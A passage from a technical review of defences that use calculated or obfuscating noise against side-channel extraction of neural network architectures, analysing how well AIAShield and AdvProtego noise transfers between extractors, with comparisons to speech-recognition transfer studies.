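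For MNIST, the search found a convolution with 4 × 4 filters followed by two fully connected layers, which reached 92.5% accuracy, against an average of 95.4% for the protected networks. For CIFAR-10, it found a convolution with 2 × 2 filters and one fully connected layer, which reached 40.0%, against an average of 60.3%. On an easy task, even the worst architecture found is nearly as good as the rest, so a decoy can do little damage. With AdvProtego, the decoys for the harder ImageNet and Caltech256 datasets were 13.6 and 28.8 percentage points worse than the protected models.

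In the AIAShield tests, every architecture trained for 15 passes through the data. An attacker who trains longer might learn more from the decoy than the models in these tests did.

### One noise pattern for many recordings

Because traces vary from run to run, AIAShield combines noise from many recordings. For untargeted noise, it takes a majority vote. For each of *n* recordings, FGSM gives a pattern Δ*Tᵢ* with the value +ε or −ε at every point. The defender adds up the patterns and keeps only the sign:

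δ = sign(Δ*T*₁ + Δ*T*₂ + … + Δ*Tₙ*)

If lowering a certain reading raises the loss on 700 out of 1,000 recordings, the final noise lowers that reading.

Because separate patterns combine poorly for targeted noise, Yan and colleagues build the targeted pattern up from one recording to the next, using *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, cuts back any value that has left the permitted range. AdvProtego uses the same accumulation for both objectives:

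1. Start with noise of zero at every point.
2. Take a recording of the protected model.
3. Set the noise to zero at every point where the hardware cannot produce it.
4. Add the noise to the recording.
5. Change the result further, with FGSM to raise the loss for the true sequence or with PGD to lower the loss for the decoy.
6. Subtract the original recording. What remains is the new noise.
7. Go back to step 2 until no recordings are left.
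8. Cut the noise back to the range that the hardware can produce.

The calculation for each recording starts from the noise built up on the earlier ones. If the patterns were calculated separately, each might lead to the decoy in a different way, and their average might not lead to it at all.

Step 3 multiplies the noise by a *mask*, a list with a one for every point where noise is possible and a zero elsewhere, to remove the impossible values. Removing them only at the end could take away parts of the noise on which its effect depended, whereas applying the mask during the calculation lets the remaining points compensate. In the published algorithm, the changes made for the last recording are not masked again, so the final cut has to remove any that the hardware cannot produce.

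Each pattern is computed for one protected architecture, so a new architecture needs a new pattern. Yan and colleagues argue that retraining the same architecture should matter little, because new weights barely change the traces. However, a fixed pattern also gives the attacker something constant to learn. In a related setting, where the attacker steals input images, Etim and colleagues found that an attacker could largely defeat a fixed disguise by retraining.

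### Ring oscillators as a noise source

To change a power trace, the defender has to draw current at chosen moments. AIAShield does this with *ring oscillators*. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, which are logic gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Because the number is odd, the signal comes back inverted after each trip around the loop, so the gates keep switching and drawing current. This lowers the supply voltage, which lowers the attacker's sensor reading.

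Each oscillator in AIAShield is a loop of three inverters and a gate that switches it on and off. The loop takes up four look-up tables, the small configurable memories that implement an FPGA's logic. The generator has 32 sets of 64 oscillators, or 2,048 in total. A processor on the chip controls them by writing a 32-bit number, in which each bit switches one set on or off.

The oscillators can only lower a reading. AIAShield's untargeted noise needs only two values, so the generator switches the oscillators off where the noise is positive and on where it is negative. If switching them on lowers the reading by 6, the result is the same as noise of +3 and −3 on top of a constant drop of 3. If the attacker subtracts the average from each trace, as Mercury's preprocessing appears to do, most of the constant drop disappears and the noise remains.

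Targeted noise takes many different values, so the generator has to produce intermediate strengths. Varying the number of active sets gives 32 strengths. The generator can also switch the sets on for anywhere from one to all ten sensor readings in a window. This makes 320 combinations, or 321 levels counting the one with everything switched off.

### Quantisation and calibration

*Quantisation* turns each calculated noise value into one of these levels. A linear conversion is

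level = round(320 · (δᵢ − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min))

If the noise ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, a value of 0.1 becomes level 192. (The formula in the AdvProtego paper multiplies by the range of the noise and divides by the range of the hardware, which would turn every value in this example into level 0. This is presumably a misprint.)

AIAShield can also square the fraction before multiplying by 320, which turns 0.1 into level 115. Lower levels switch on fewer oscillators and save power, but the noise then matches the calculation less closely and protects less well.

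The harder problem is that a command does not always have the same effect. When the oscillators switch on, the reading first dips too low, and when they switch off, it briefly rises too high. The size of these swings can depend on the previous command. AIAShield corrects for them with a calibration loop:

1. Play the commands in the order in which the noise uses them, and average ten consecutive sensor readings for each.
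2. Measure the remaining commands, which this noise does not use.
3. Sort all 321 commands by their readings and build a table that assigns one command to each level.
4. Play the noise again using the table, and convert the measured readings back into levels.
5. Wherever the measured level differs from the intended one, adjust the setting by one level. Repeat the procedure until the total error is small enough.

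The total error is Σ|*nᵢ* − *oᵢ*|, where *nᵢ* is the intended level at point *i* and *oᵢ* is the measured level. Measuring the commands in their real order matters because each command has after-effects on the next.

Calibration makes the noise accurate at the defender's sensor. The attacker's sensor is elsewhere on the chip, and the Mercury experiments showed that readings change with position. The noise can therefore be less effective at the attacker's sensor, even if the surrogate is an exact copy of the attacker's extractor.

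### Noise in caches and GPU memory

AdvProtego uses the same calculation for other side channels and changes only the recording and the injection. Its CPU version protects against an attack called Flush+Reload. The attacker removes a shared library function from the processor's cache, waits, and then times how long it takes to load the function again. A short load time means another program has used the function in the meantime. The functions are from OpenBLAS, a library for the matrix calculations in neural networks, and the order of the calls reveals the network's layers.

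Such a trace records whether any calls took place in an interval, but not how many, so the noise has only two values. Each command consists of a delay and a function name. A separate program waits for that delay and then calls the function. No calibration is necessary. Extra calls can suggest layers that do not exist, but they cannot hide a real call.

In the GPU version, the attacker sees how much data each kernel reads and writes and how long it runs. The defender can easily add memory traffic but can't easily control how long another program's kernel runs, so the mask sets all running-time noise to zero. The defender runs dummy kernels that read or write a chosen amount of data. Compilers normally delete code whose result is never used, so Yan and colleagues made each step of the dummy kernels depend on the one before. A calibration loop then matches the measured traffic to the intended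 amounts.

The main tests added at most 1 KB of traffic. By comparison, a single 224 × 224 colour image takes up about 600 KB when stored as 32-bit numbers.

### What the noise costs

The generator and its control circuits occupy 8,251 look-up tables and 170 flip-flops, which store single bits, on the FPGA. They increase the protected accelerator's look-up tables by 10.1% and its flip-flops by 0.1%. Yan and colleagues present this as the smallest relative increase among the defences they compare. The comparison favours them because their accelerator is much larger than the circuits the other defences protect. One defence for an AES cipher circuit uses 321 look-up tables, but these make up 12.1% of a small circuit.

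Using the design software, they estimate that the generator consumes 0.001 watts, out of 1.737 watts for the whole design. That is surprisingly low for a circuit that has to draw enough current to disturb the supply voltage.

They measured a change in the protected model's running time of −0.05% for the CPU version, which they attribute to random variation between runs, and +0.09% for the GPU version. Accuracy did not change, and tests with ResNets of 18 to 152 layers showed no measurable slowdown. They also report no additional arithmetic, which must refer to the protected model alone, since the dummy kernels and extra function calls add work.

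### Changing the model instead of the trace

*Architecture obfuscation* protects the layer sequence without adding noise. The defender rewrites the protected model so that it produces the same outputs through different calculations. Its side-channel trace is then the real trace of a different architecture.

Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, use eight kinds of change. Some of them split one convolution into several smaller ones, insert layers that pass their input on unchanged, or pad filters with zeros. Others change how the compiler combines and schedules the operations. A genetic algorithm looks for the best combination of changes to the layer sequence. It keeps the better half of its candidates in each round, and mixes and randomly alters them to produce new ones. Each candidate's score is

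mean LER / (*e* + ((*t* − (1 + *B*)·*t*₀)/*t*₀)²)

where *t*₀ and *t* are the running times before and after the changes, *B* is the permitted slowdown and *e* is a small constant. The score is high when the layer error rate (LER) is high and the running time is close to the permitted limit.

NeurObfuscator needs surrogate extractors to calculate this error rate. Li and colleagues trained 15 recurrent extractors with CTC, five sizes for each of three kinds of leakage. With a 2% slowdown, the search disguised a ResNet-18 so that the extracted sequence was 44 edits away from the original, an error rate of 244%. They measured this with three of the extractors that had guided the search, so the result does not show how well the disguise works against an unfamiliar extractor.

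Obfuscation still depends less on transfer than noise does, because even an extractor that reads an obfuscated trace perfectly finds the disguised architecture. Noise leaves the protected model's calculations unchanged, so an extractor that reads a noisy trace perfectly finds the real one.

ObfuNAS makes full use of this and needs no surrogate extractor. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker reads the disguised architecture without error and can train it as well as the defender could. They search for the disguised architecture with the lowest accuracy after training, within a limit on added arithmetic. Their seven kinds of change include replacing average pooling with an equivalent convolution and adding connections that the model multiplies by zero. These changes do not alter the protected model's outputs, but they make the disguised architecture harder to train from scratch.

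The table gives results for three image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues left out NeurObfuscator's changes to the compiler for this comparison.

| Protected model's accuracy | Attacker's copy with NeurObfuscator | Attacker's copy with ObfuNAS |
|---|---|---|
| 84.61% | 87.11% | 82.65% |
| 89.63% | 91.73% | 87.02% |
| 93.67% | 93.53% | 92.94% |

ObfuNAS added no arithmetic to two of these models and 14% to the third. It worked less well on AlphaNet, a family of efficient ImageNet classifiers, where the copy's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point and sometimes rose.

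The losses are small because every disguise must still be able to perform the protected model's task. A decoy doesn't have to, so it can be a two-layer network, which is why AIAShield's decoy for CIFAR-10 is 20 points worse than the protected models. The attacker incurs that loss only if the noise steers the extractor to the decoy.

Yan and colleagues also object that ObfuNAS lowers the protected model's accuracy by about 1%. This seems to be a misreading, since ObfuNAS preserves the model's answers and the accuracy losses Zhou and colleagues report are the attacker's. Their other objection, that obfuscation requires permission to alter the model, is sounder. Someone who runs a model supplied by another company may not have that permission, but may still be able to run a noise generator beside it.

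## How is transfer measured, and what do the results show?

Yan and colleagues measure in two ways how badly their noise misleads an unseen extractor. They count the wrong layers in the extracted sequence, then train a network from that sequence and measure its accuracy. The two measures can give conflicting results. In one of their tests, an older type of noise produced a layer error of 75%, yet the extracted architectures performed slightly better than the protected ones.

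### Layer error rate

Like Mercury's error rate, the layer error rate (LER) is the number of edits needed to correct the extracted sequence, divided by the length of the true one. Suppose a protected model has five layers and the extractor returns six ("fc" stands for a fully connected layer):

| | Sequence |
|---|---|
| True | conv, relu, pool, fc, softmax |
| Extracted | conv, conv, relu, fc, fc, softmax |

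Deleting one of the two convolutions and changing the first fc to pool gives the true sequence. That is two edits for five layers, so the LER is 2/5, or 40%.

Hu and colleagues took the measure from speech recognition. They average it over all the networks in a test, which gives networks with few layers a lot of influence. One wrong layer adds 50 percentage points to the measure for a two-layer network and about 6 for a 16-layer network.

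LER can exceed 100%, as it did for the ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues disguised, because an extractor can return more layers than the model has. A higher value does not always mean better protection. An extractor that finds all five layers of the model above in the right order but adds seven that do not exist has an LER of 140%, while one that returns nothing has an LER of 100%, even though the attacker learns less from the second.

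All mistakes also count equally, so giving a convolution the wrong width counts as much as mistaking it for a softmax layer. Hu and colleagues' extractor rarely missed or wrongly added a normalisation or ReLU layer, and when it did, it could still get the more important convolutional and fully connected layers right.

For targeted noise, Yan and colleagues also calculate the LER between the extracted sequence and the decoy, where a low value is good for the defender. This measure is coarse because the decoys are short. The CIFAR-10 decoy has two layers, so a single extraction can only score 0%, 50%, 100%, 150% and so on, and an empty list scores 100%. An average of 69.1% corresponds to about 1.4 edits. It could mean that every extraction came close to the decoy without matching it, or that half matched it exactly and the rest were far off. The share of exact matches would show which, but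 neither the AIAShield nor the AdvProtego paper reports it.

### Accuracy of the extracted architecture

For the second measure, Yan and colleagues train each extracted architecture under the same conditions and test it. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) review 47 papers on copying image classifiers through queries and point out that a copy's accuracy means little without the original's. The AIAShield paper gives both accuracies, and the AdvProtego paper gives the difference between them.

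Even the difference is hard to interpret here, because the protected models are random networks, with an average accuracy of 60.3% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who ignored the trace and drew an architecture from the same random generator would reach the same average, so a perfect extraction gains the attacker no accuracy in this test. For the same reason, noise that causes extraction errors lowers accuracy only if it pushes the extractor towards poor architectures. Extracted accuracy is therefore a fairly good measure of whether the noise steers the extractor, but a poor measure of how valuable a carefully designed network would be to a thief.

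The accuracy also depends partly on the pooling sizes and fully connected layer widths, which the labels don't include, so whoever trains the network has to choose them.

### One surrogate and four other extractors

Yan and colleagues test transfer with five extractors. They calculate all the noise on one, the surrogate, and test it on the other four. The surrogate is built like Mercury's CNN-RNN-CTC extractor and has three convolutional layers. Three of the others have the same design but with one, two and five convolutional layers. The last is a Transformer like Mercury's, and is the only one that differs from the surrogate in more than depth. The protected models are the 200 random networks, which they run on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

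The AdvProtego paper presents the targeted results as drops in accuracy that match the AIAShield figures to the decimal, so the two papers describe the same experiment and do not independently confirm the result. Yan and colleagues report results for the four unseen extractors only on power traces. They also varied the surrogate's quality in a test whose baseline matches their GPU result, but they do not describe the extractor under attack in that test. AdvProtego's LERs of 115% to 157% on processor caches and GPU memory therefore do not show how well noise transfers between different extractor designs on those side channels.

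### Untargeted noise

Yan and colleagues plot each extractor's LER against the number of active oscillator sets, for both calculated and random noise. On both datasets, calculated noise causes clearly more errors than random noise in all four unseen extractors, including the Transformer. The highest LER values are around 120% to 130%.

On CIFAR-10, however, every curve in the plot stays above 60%, so an extractor facing random noise also gets most of the sequence wrong. Much of the advantage of calculated noise is in the range near and above 100%, where a further rise may only mean that the extractor has added more layers that don't exist.

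The two kinds of noise may also differ in strength. Yan and colleagues match them by the maximum number of active sets, and their untargeted noise switches between zero and this maximum. If it spends half its time at each, and the random noise takes every level from zero to the maximum equally often, the random noise has a third of the variance. Some of the gap between the curves would then come from stronger noise rather than a better pattern.

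Yan and colleagues also compared AIAShield with a sine wave with added Gaussian noise, and with a feedback method that switches the oscillators in response to sensor readings to flatten the power curve. They tested all three baselines with up to 8 active sets in one experiment and up to 32 in another. The table gives the LER measured against the true architecture.

| Rival noise | MNIST, up to 8 sets | MNIST, up to 32 sets | CIFAR-10, up to 8 sets | CIFAR-10, up to 32 sets |
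|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.6% | 94.6% | 84.5% | 37.1% |
| Gaussian sine wave | 70.5% | 73.3% | 89.1% | 74.9% |
| Feedback | 95.4% | 98.3% | 49.2% | 74.3% |

With up to 8 active sets, the error from AdvProtego's noise reaches 144.1% on MNIST and 128.3% on CIFAR-10, well above all three rivals. More active sets should cause more errors, and the rivals' results on MNIST fit this. On CIFAR-10, however, the error from random noise, one of the rivals, falls from 84.5% to 37.1% when the maximum number of active sets rises fourfold. Either the two experiments differed in some other way or the results vary by tens of percentage points between experiments.

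Yan and colleagues also tested AdvProtego on the GPU with individual steps removed. The full method has an LER of 156.7%. The LER fell to 65.6% when they stopped accumulating the noise over many recordings, not far above the 56% to 58% of two rival methods, and to 17.1% when they removed quantisation and calibration. Activity added in the wrong amounts thus disturbed the extractor very little, which suggests that the pattern matters, although the uncalibrated noise may just have been weaker. They conclude that the noise loses transferability without these steps, but they do not break the results down by extractor, so the experiment cannot show which steps help transfer.

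### Targeted noise

In the targeted test, the noise is meant to make every extractor return the decoy. The first two rows of the table show the accuracy of the protected models and of the decoy. The decoy's accuracy is the best result the defender can hope for.

| | CIFAR-10, LER to decoy | CIFAR-10, accuracy | MNIST, LER to decoy | MNIST, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected models | – | 60.3% | – | 95.4% |
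| Decoy | 0% | 40.0% | 0% | 92.5% |
| Surrogate (3 convolutional layers) | 69.1% | 42.9% | 44.3% | 93.8% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 91.6% | 49.8% | 73.5% | 94.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 78.0% | 45.1% | 11.7% | 92.4% |
| 5 convolutional layers | 81.8% | 48.3% | 80.9% | 94.6% |
| Transformer | 97.5% | 49.9% | 62.3% | 94.6% |

Yan and colleagues conclude from these results that their noise transfers, because the extracted models are less accurate than the protected models in every case. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since the closer an extractor comes to the decoy, the less accurate the network it yields.

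One result on MNIST is good evidence that a decoy can transfer. Yan and colleagues had not used the extractor with two convolutional layers to calculate the noise, but its LER to the decoy is 11.7%, or about 0.35 edits per extraction. Every extraction that differs from the decoy needs at least one edit, so at least 65% of the extractions must have matched the decoy exactly.

The Transformer's result on CIFAR-10 is much weaker. An LER of 97.5% means that its output is on average almost two edits away from the two-layer decoy, about as far as an empty list would be. Two edits can add at most two layers, so the Transformer's sequences have at most about four layers on average. The protected networks have 2 to 16 layers, and would average nine if every length were equally common. The noise seems to make the Transformer miss many of the real layers without making it output the decoy. The extracted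 networks may then perform poorly just because they are short. Training random networks of the same length would show whether this explains the drop.

On MNIST, noise transferred to the Transformer lowers the attacker's accuracy by only 0.8 points, whereas a perfect hit on the decoy would lower it by 2.9 points.

### Comparison with rival noise

The protected models' accuracy is a generous baseline for the targeted noise, because some rival noise also lowers the extracted accuracy. On CIFAR-10, random noise lowers it to 51.8% and feedback noise to 51.5%, while the Gaussian sine wave raises it to 63.0%. The next table compares the targeted noise first with the protected models and then with feedback noise, the most effective rival. The percentages in brackets are the share of the surrogate's result that each extractor retains.

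| Extractor | Points below the protected models | Points below feedback noise |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 17.4 | 8.6 |
| 1 convolutional layer | 10.5 (60%) | 1.7 (20%) |
| 2 convolutional layers | 15.2 (87%) | 6.4 (74%) |
| 5 convolutional layers | 12.0 (69%) | 3.2 (37%) |
| Transformer | 10.4 (60%) | 1.6 (19%) |

Sixty percent of the effect carries over to the Transformer when it is measured against the protected models. Only about a fifth of the advantage over noise that needs no surrogate remains, and the margin is less than two percentage points. The comparison with noise is also uncertain, because Yan and colleagues report only the layer error for random noise on the Transformer, not the accuracy of the extracted architectures. Random or feedback noise might lower that accuracy more or less than in the figures used here.

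The MNIST results are more favourable to AIAShield. All three rivals raise the extracted accuracy, to between 96.1% and 97.3%, whereas AIAShield's targeted noise lowers it on every extractor. The rivals' sequences are also much further from the decoy on both datasets, as expected, since the rivals are not designed to match it.

A sign error in the AdvProtego paper makes two rival defences, random noise and feedback noise, look worse than they are. The paper lists their accuracy drops on CIFAR-10 as −8.5% and −8.8%, which would mean that the attacker's architecture had improved. According to the AIAShield paper, accuracy fell by those amounts.

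Both papers also state that the defence works even better on the extractor with two convolutional layers than on the surrogate. This is true on MNIST, where extracted accuracy is 92.4% for the extractor and 93.8% for the surrogate, but not on CIFAR-10, where it is 45.1% for the extractor and 42.9% for the surrogate.

Even the MNIST difference may be due to chance. Yan and colleagues moved the noise generator further from the attacker's sensor and repeated the targeted test on the surrogate. The LER to the MNIST decoy fell from 44.3% to 15.3%, almost as low as on the extractor with two convolutional layers, and the extracted accuracy fell to 93.2%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy fell from 42.9% to 42.0%. There is no obvious reason why greater distance should make the noise more precise, so these differences roughly indicate how much the results vary by chance.

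Neither paper reports a standard deviation or repeated training runs, so a margin of 1.6 points is hard to judge. For example, if the accuracies of 200 extracted networks had a standard deviation of 15 points, their average would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The difference between two such independent averages would have a standard error of 1.5 points, about as large as the margin.

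The extractors probably also differed in accuracy before any noise was added. In the Mercury experiments on MNIST, the surrogate's design had a clean error of 2%, and the other four designs had clean errors of 12% to 15%. The AIAShield paper does not report the clean errors of its five extractors or the accuracy of the architectures they extract from clean traces. Some of the differences between them may therefore not be due to the noise.

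### What a sound transfer test needs

Running every extractor on clean traces would provide the missing baseline. In tests on images, Wang and colleagues go further and use only images that all the models classify correctly before any noise is added. This is less practical for layer sequences. If an extractor gets each layer wrong with a probability of 15%, independently of the others, it reads 72% of two-layer networks perfectly but only 7% of 16-layer networks, so the test would consist mostly of short networks. Keeping all the networks and reporting how far the noise raises each extractor's error above its clean value is simpler.

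Every extractor also needs a run with random noise of the same variance as the calculated noise or, better, with the calculated noise applied at the wrong time.

Researchers use two ratios to measure how much of the noise's effect transfers. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), on malware detectors, divides the success rate on the attacked model by the success rate on the surrogate. Wang and colleagues divide the success rate on the attacked model by the success rate of noise calculated on that model itself, which accounts for some models being harder to mislead than others. Applying this second ratio to AIAShield would require targeted noise calculated on the Transformer. If that noise lowered the extracted accuracy to 49%, the Transformer would be hard to mislead, and the surrogate's noise would achieve almost all of the possible effect. If it lowered the accuracy to 41%, nearly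 half of the possible effect would have been lost in transfer.

A comparison of untargeted and targeted noise should calculate both with the same method, but AIAShield uses FGSM for untargeted noise and PGD for targeted noise. On malware detectors, the ratio of success on the attacked model to success on the surrogate was on average 19.4% higher for FGSM than for PGD, even though both had the same aim. The change of method could therefore explain part of the difference between AIAShield's untargeted and targeted results.

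A result from a single surrogate can also mislead, because transfer rates can vary widely between surrogates. Wang and colleagues calculated noise on an ordinary ResNet-50 with PGD, and it fooled other image classifiers 6.2% of the time on average. With the same method and the same limit of 16 brightness steps, noise from a Swin-B classifier trained to resist noise fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time.

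The remedy is to use each model in turn as the surrogate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) does this for classifiers of medical images. It covers 3,500 combinations, drawn from four convolutional networks, three transformers, four datasets, five noise strengths and seven methods. However, it tests noise only within each family, so it has no results for noise transferred from a convolutional network to a transformer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) combines four surrogates with eight attacked models and reports averages over the 32 pairs.

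Noise calculated on one of the five extractors can be tested on each of the other four, which gives 20 possible transfers. Yan and colleagues measured four of them. The other 16 include noise calculated on the Transformer and tested on the CNN-RNN-CTC extractors. Computing time is hardly an obstacle, because the Mercury paper reports that training takes about six hours on one graphics card. Training each of the five extractors five times from different starting weights would therefore take about 150 hours. Playing all the additional noise on the FPGA may take longer, but a smaller sample of protected networks would be enough to show how much the results vary.

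Averages over many extractors can hide a failure. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks attacks including an iterative form of FGSM, which fools the surrogate, a ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time. Its average success rate is 27.7% across 13 models including the surrogate, but 21.7% without the surrogate and only 7.5% on one vision transformer. In the same benchmark, some newer methods do no better than established ones under the same settings.

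Oliynyk and colleagues urge researchers to publish such negative results, above all for defences. Etim and colleagues published one for their method of disguising input images, which lowered the protected model's accuracy more than the attacker's.

A defender cannot choose the attacker's extractor, so the most important result is the one for the extractor against which the noise is least effective. For AIAShield's targeted noise on CIFAR-10, that extractor is the Transformer, at 49.9%, compared with the 42.9% that Yan and colleagues measured on their own surrogate.

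## When does transfer fail although the attacker has not adapted?

Noise can fail even if the attacker doesn't know about the defence and has trained the extractor only on clean traces. The defender may have calculated the noise on a weak surrogate, or the noise may not suit new recordings or the available hardware. Steering an extractor to a decoy is also harder than causing errors, and noise may not transfer well between very different kinds of network. Yan and colleagues tested the effects of the surrogate and the hardware on real traces. Most of the evidence on decoys and architecture differences comes from speech recognition and image classification.

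### Weak surrogates

Yan and colleagues compared AdvProtego's usual surrogate with three weaker ones, which were undertrained or less accurate at identifying layers. In the table, the surrogate's own error is its LER on noise-free traces. If the attacker extracted the decoy exactly, the accuracy of the extracted architecture would fall by 13.6 points.

| Surrogate's own error | LER caused by its noise | Drop in extracted accuracy |
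|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 156.7% | 10.3 points |
| 14.3% | 140.1% | 8.7 points |
| 38.2% | 80.3% | 4.9 points |
| 80.4% | 77.9% | 4.1 points |

The LER falls by 60 points as the surrogate's error rises from 14.3% to 38.2%, but by only another 2.4 points as the error rises further to 80.4%. Mercury's extractors had test errors of 2% to 16%, so a surrogate of that quality should be good enough if power traces follow the same pattern, which is uncertain because this test probably used GPU traces.

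The gradient account explains the decline. A poorly trained surrogate has not learned which parts of the trace identify the layers, so its gradient points towards changes that matter little to an accurate extractor. More surprisingly, noise from a surrogate with an error of 80.4% still caused more errors than the two rival kinds of noise that Yan and colleagues tried on the GPU. The surrogate may have learned some of the leakage, or its noise may have a shape that disturbs any extractor.

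This assumes that the extractor under attack stayed the same throughout, which the AdvProtego paper does not specify. If each surrogate was tested against its own noise, the weakest surrogate made slightly fewer errors with the noise (77.9%) than without it (80.4%), so the noise gave no protection. If the extractor was always the accurate one, the first row involves no transfer, because the surrogate and extractor are the same model. Part of the fall from 156.7% to 140.1% would then come from moving the noise to a different model.

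### New recordings and real hardware

Even with a good surrogate, transfer fails if the noise fits only one recording or if the generator cannot produce it. Yan and colleagues removed AdvProtego's steps one at a time on the GPU, measuring the LER with untargeted noise and the drop in accuracy with targeted noise.

| Version of AdvProtego | LER | Drop in extracted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 156.7% | 10.3 points |
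| Without accumulation over recordings | 65.6% | 3.4 points |
| Without the mask | 76.6% | 6.5 points |
| Without quantisation and calibration | 17.1% | 1.5 points |

Without accumulation, the noise overfits to one recording and fails on new ones, much as it can overfit to one surrogate and fail on new models.

Without the mask, the calculation can rely on changes in running time that the GPU generator cannot produce. The generator then adds only the memory traffic, although the calculation was based on the traffic and the timing changes acting together.

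Leaving out quantisation and calibration did the most damage, giving an LER of 17.1%, compared with 77.9% for the weakest surrogate's noise. On this GPU, producing the noise accurately therefore seems to matter more than having a good surrogate. This result does not apply to the CPU version, which needs no calibration.

Yan and colleagues also tried an earlier defence by Picek and colleagues, who had calculated noise to protect cipher circuits and tested it only on recorded data. On the GPU, this defence produced an LER of just 1.6%. Evidently, calculated noise that works in simulation can fail almost completely on a real machine.

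### Moving the noise generator

The position of the noise generator on the chip mattered much less. In the AIAShield tests, Yan and colleagues placed it near the attacker's sensor and then at a more distant position. From the distant position, untargeted noise caused an LER of 80.9% on one dataset with one active set of oscillators and 109.0% with seven, and the LER stayed above 105% with up to 14 sets. On the other dataset, it rose from 76.0% with one set to 101.5% with 14.

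Targeted noise also kept its effect, and the extracted accuracy fell slightly on both datasets. On MNIST, the LER measured against the true architecture dropped from 98.1% to 67.2%. This drop does not necessarily mean weaker protection, because the extracted sequences had moved closer to the decoy, and a three-layer decoy can share some layers with the protected network.

The shared power wiring may be why distance had so little effect. Calibration may also have helped, but Yan and colleagues do not report whether they recalibrated the noise after moving the generator. If they did, they fitted the noise to the same sensor they tested it on, which a real defender could not do.

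The AdvProtego evaluation also simulated changes in temperature and voltage by adding Gaussian noise to the traces. The LER stayed high at every setting. This test was easier than it seems, because only the mean of the noise varied. A higher mean shifts the whole trace by the same amount, and an attacker can remove the shift by subtracting each trace's average. The differences between runs that make accumulation necessary are more complicated than a uniform shift.

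### Why chosen transcripts rarely transfer in speech recognition

Like the CNN-RNN-CTC extractor, speech recognisers turn a long signal into a short sequence of labels, and many also use recurrent layers and CTC. An attacker who wants a recogniser to output a chosen sentence has the same task as a defender who wants an extractor to output a decoy.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, investigated why such targeted noise rarely transfers. They began with DeepSpeech, a widely used recogniser, but none of their noise transferred, whichever part of the system they changed. They attributed this to the size of the model and its training data, and built a much smaller recogniser on which they could see the effect of each change.

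The small recogniser has about 250,000 weights and identifies the spoken digits one to nine in one-second recordings. It cuts the audio into overlapping frames and summarises the frequencies in each frame with a fixed formula (MFCC). A recurrent network then assigns a letter to each frame, and a final step merges the letters into a word.

Abdullah and colleagues trained five copies of a model with the same design, data and random seed. For each copy, they calculated noise to make it classify recordings of each digit as every other digit, and kept a noisy recording only if that copy gave the intended digit more than 99% confidence. When they tested these recordings on the other four copies, those copies output the intended digit 42% of the time. Targeted noise can therefore fail to transfer more often than it succeeds, even between models trained in nearly the same way.

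They then changed one feature at a time and retrained all five copies.

| Change | Targeted noise that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a letter per frame | 99% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCC | 60% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of audio | 19% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
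| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

The way the model produces its output had the largest effect on transfer. If a recogniser outputs one label for the whole recording, the noise has to cause only one specific error. When the recogniser labels every frame, a few frames that the noise fails to change can prevent it from outputting the intended word. The same can happen in an extractor, where a single frame with an unintended label can add a layer to the decoy.

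The result for four digits is close to the 3% (0.42⁴) expected if each digit transfers independently with a probability of 0.42. On the same assumption, a sequence of two labels would transfer 18% of the time and a sequence of 16 about once in a million attempts. Short decoys should therefore transfer more easily than long ones, and AIAShield's search for bad architectures happened to produce very short ones.

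Length is not the only influence, though. The outputs of AIAShield's four unseen extractors averaged about 1.7 edits from both the two-layer CIFAR-10 decoy and the three-layer MNIST decoy.

Mercury's CNN-RNN-CTC extractor labels every frame and has recurrent layers, both of which made transfer harder in Abdullah and colleagues' experiments. It uses 16 layer labels, a number between the nine and 30 words used in those experiments. Its recurrent layers are also more complex than those of the small recogniser, and Abdullah and colleagues expect greater complexity to reduce transfer further. Mercury is therefore one of the harder cases for a defender planting a decoy.

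An extractor that chooses from a list of known models should be easier to steer, because it outputs a single label. The classifier that Chaudhuri and colleagues used to identify families of language models works this way, but nobody appears to have tested targeted noise on it.

### Disagreement about the cause, and an exception

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that transfer may depend more on the robustness of the noise than on the similarity of the models. On this view, earlier targeted noise failed to transfer because it was fitted too closely to DeepSpeech. The survey contrasts this with CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise while computing its targeted noise, so that the result had to survive small disturbances. That targeted noise transferred from a recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit to one from the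 Chinese company iFlytek.

The two explanations are compatible. Abdullah and colleagues used the same basic method throughout to calculate the noise, so their results show how much the recogniser's design matters with that method. A better method might raise all the percentages. AdvProtego's accumulation over many recordings has a similar purpose to CommanderSong's random noise, since both favour noise that still works despite variation.

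Targeted noise does transfer between some speech recognisers. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) demonstrated this for Wav2Vec2, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM, which learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts (self-supervised learning) before they learn to transcribe. Olivier and colleagues removed parts of the training and identified self-supervised learning as the main cause of the transfer.

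Mercury's extractors learn only from labelled traces, so this exception does not cover them. That could change if attackers start training on unlabelled traces, which are easier to collect.

### Untargeted noise between speech recognisers

Noise that only has to cause errors transfers much better. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) calculated a single pattern of about nine seconds that disrupts almost any English recording. Their method resembles AdvProtego's. They went through 5,000 recordings, using DeepSpeech's CTC loss to add a little more noise whenever a recording was still too easy to understand. They counted the noise as successful if it changed the recogniser's own transcript by more than half its length.

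They then tested the pattern on WaveNet, a recogniser with a different architecture, which they had not used in the calculation. The table gives the success rates at four noise levels relative to the speech.

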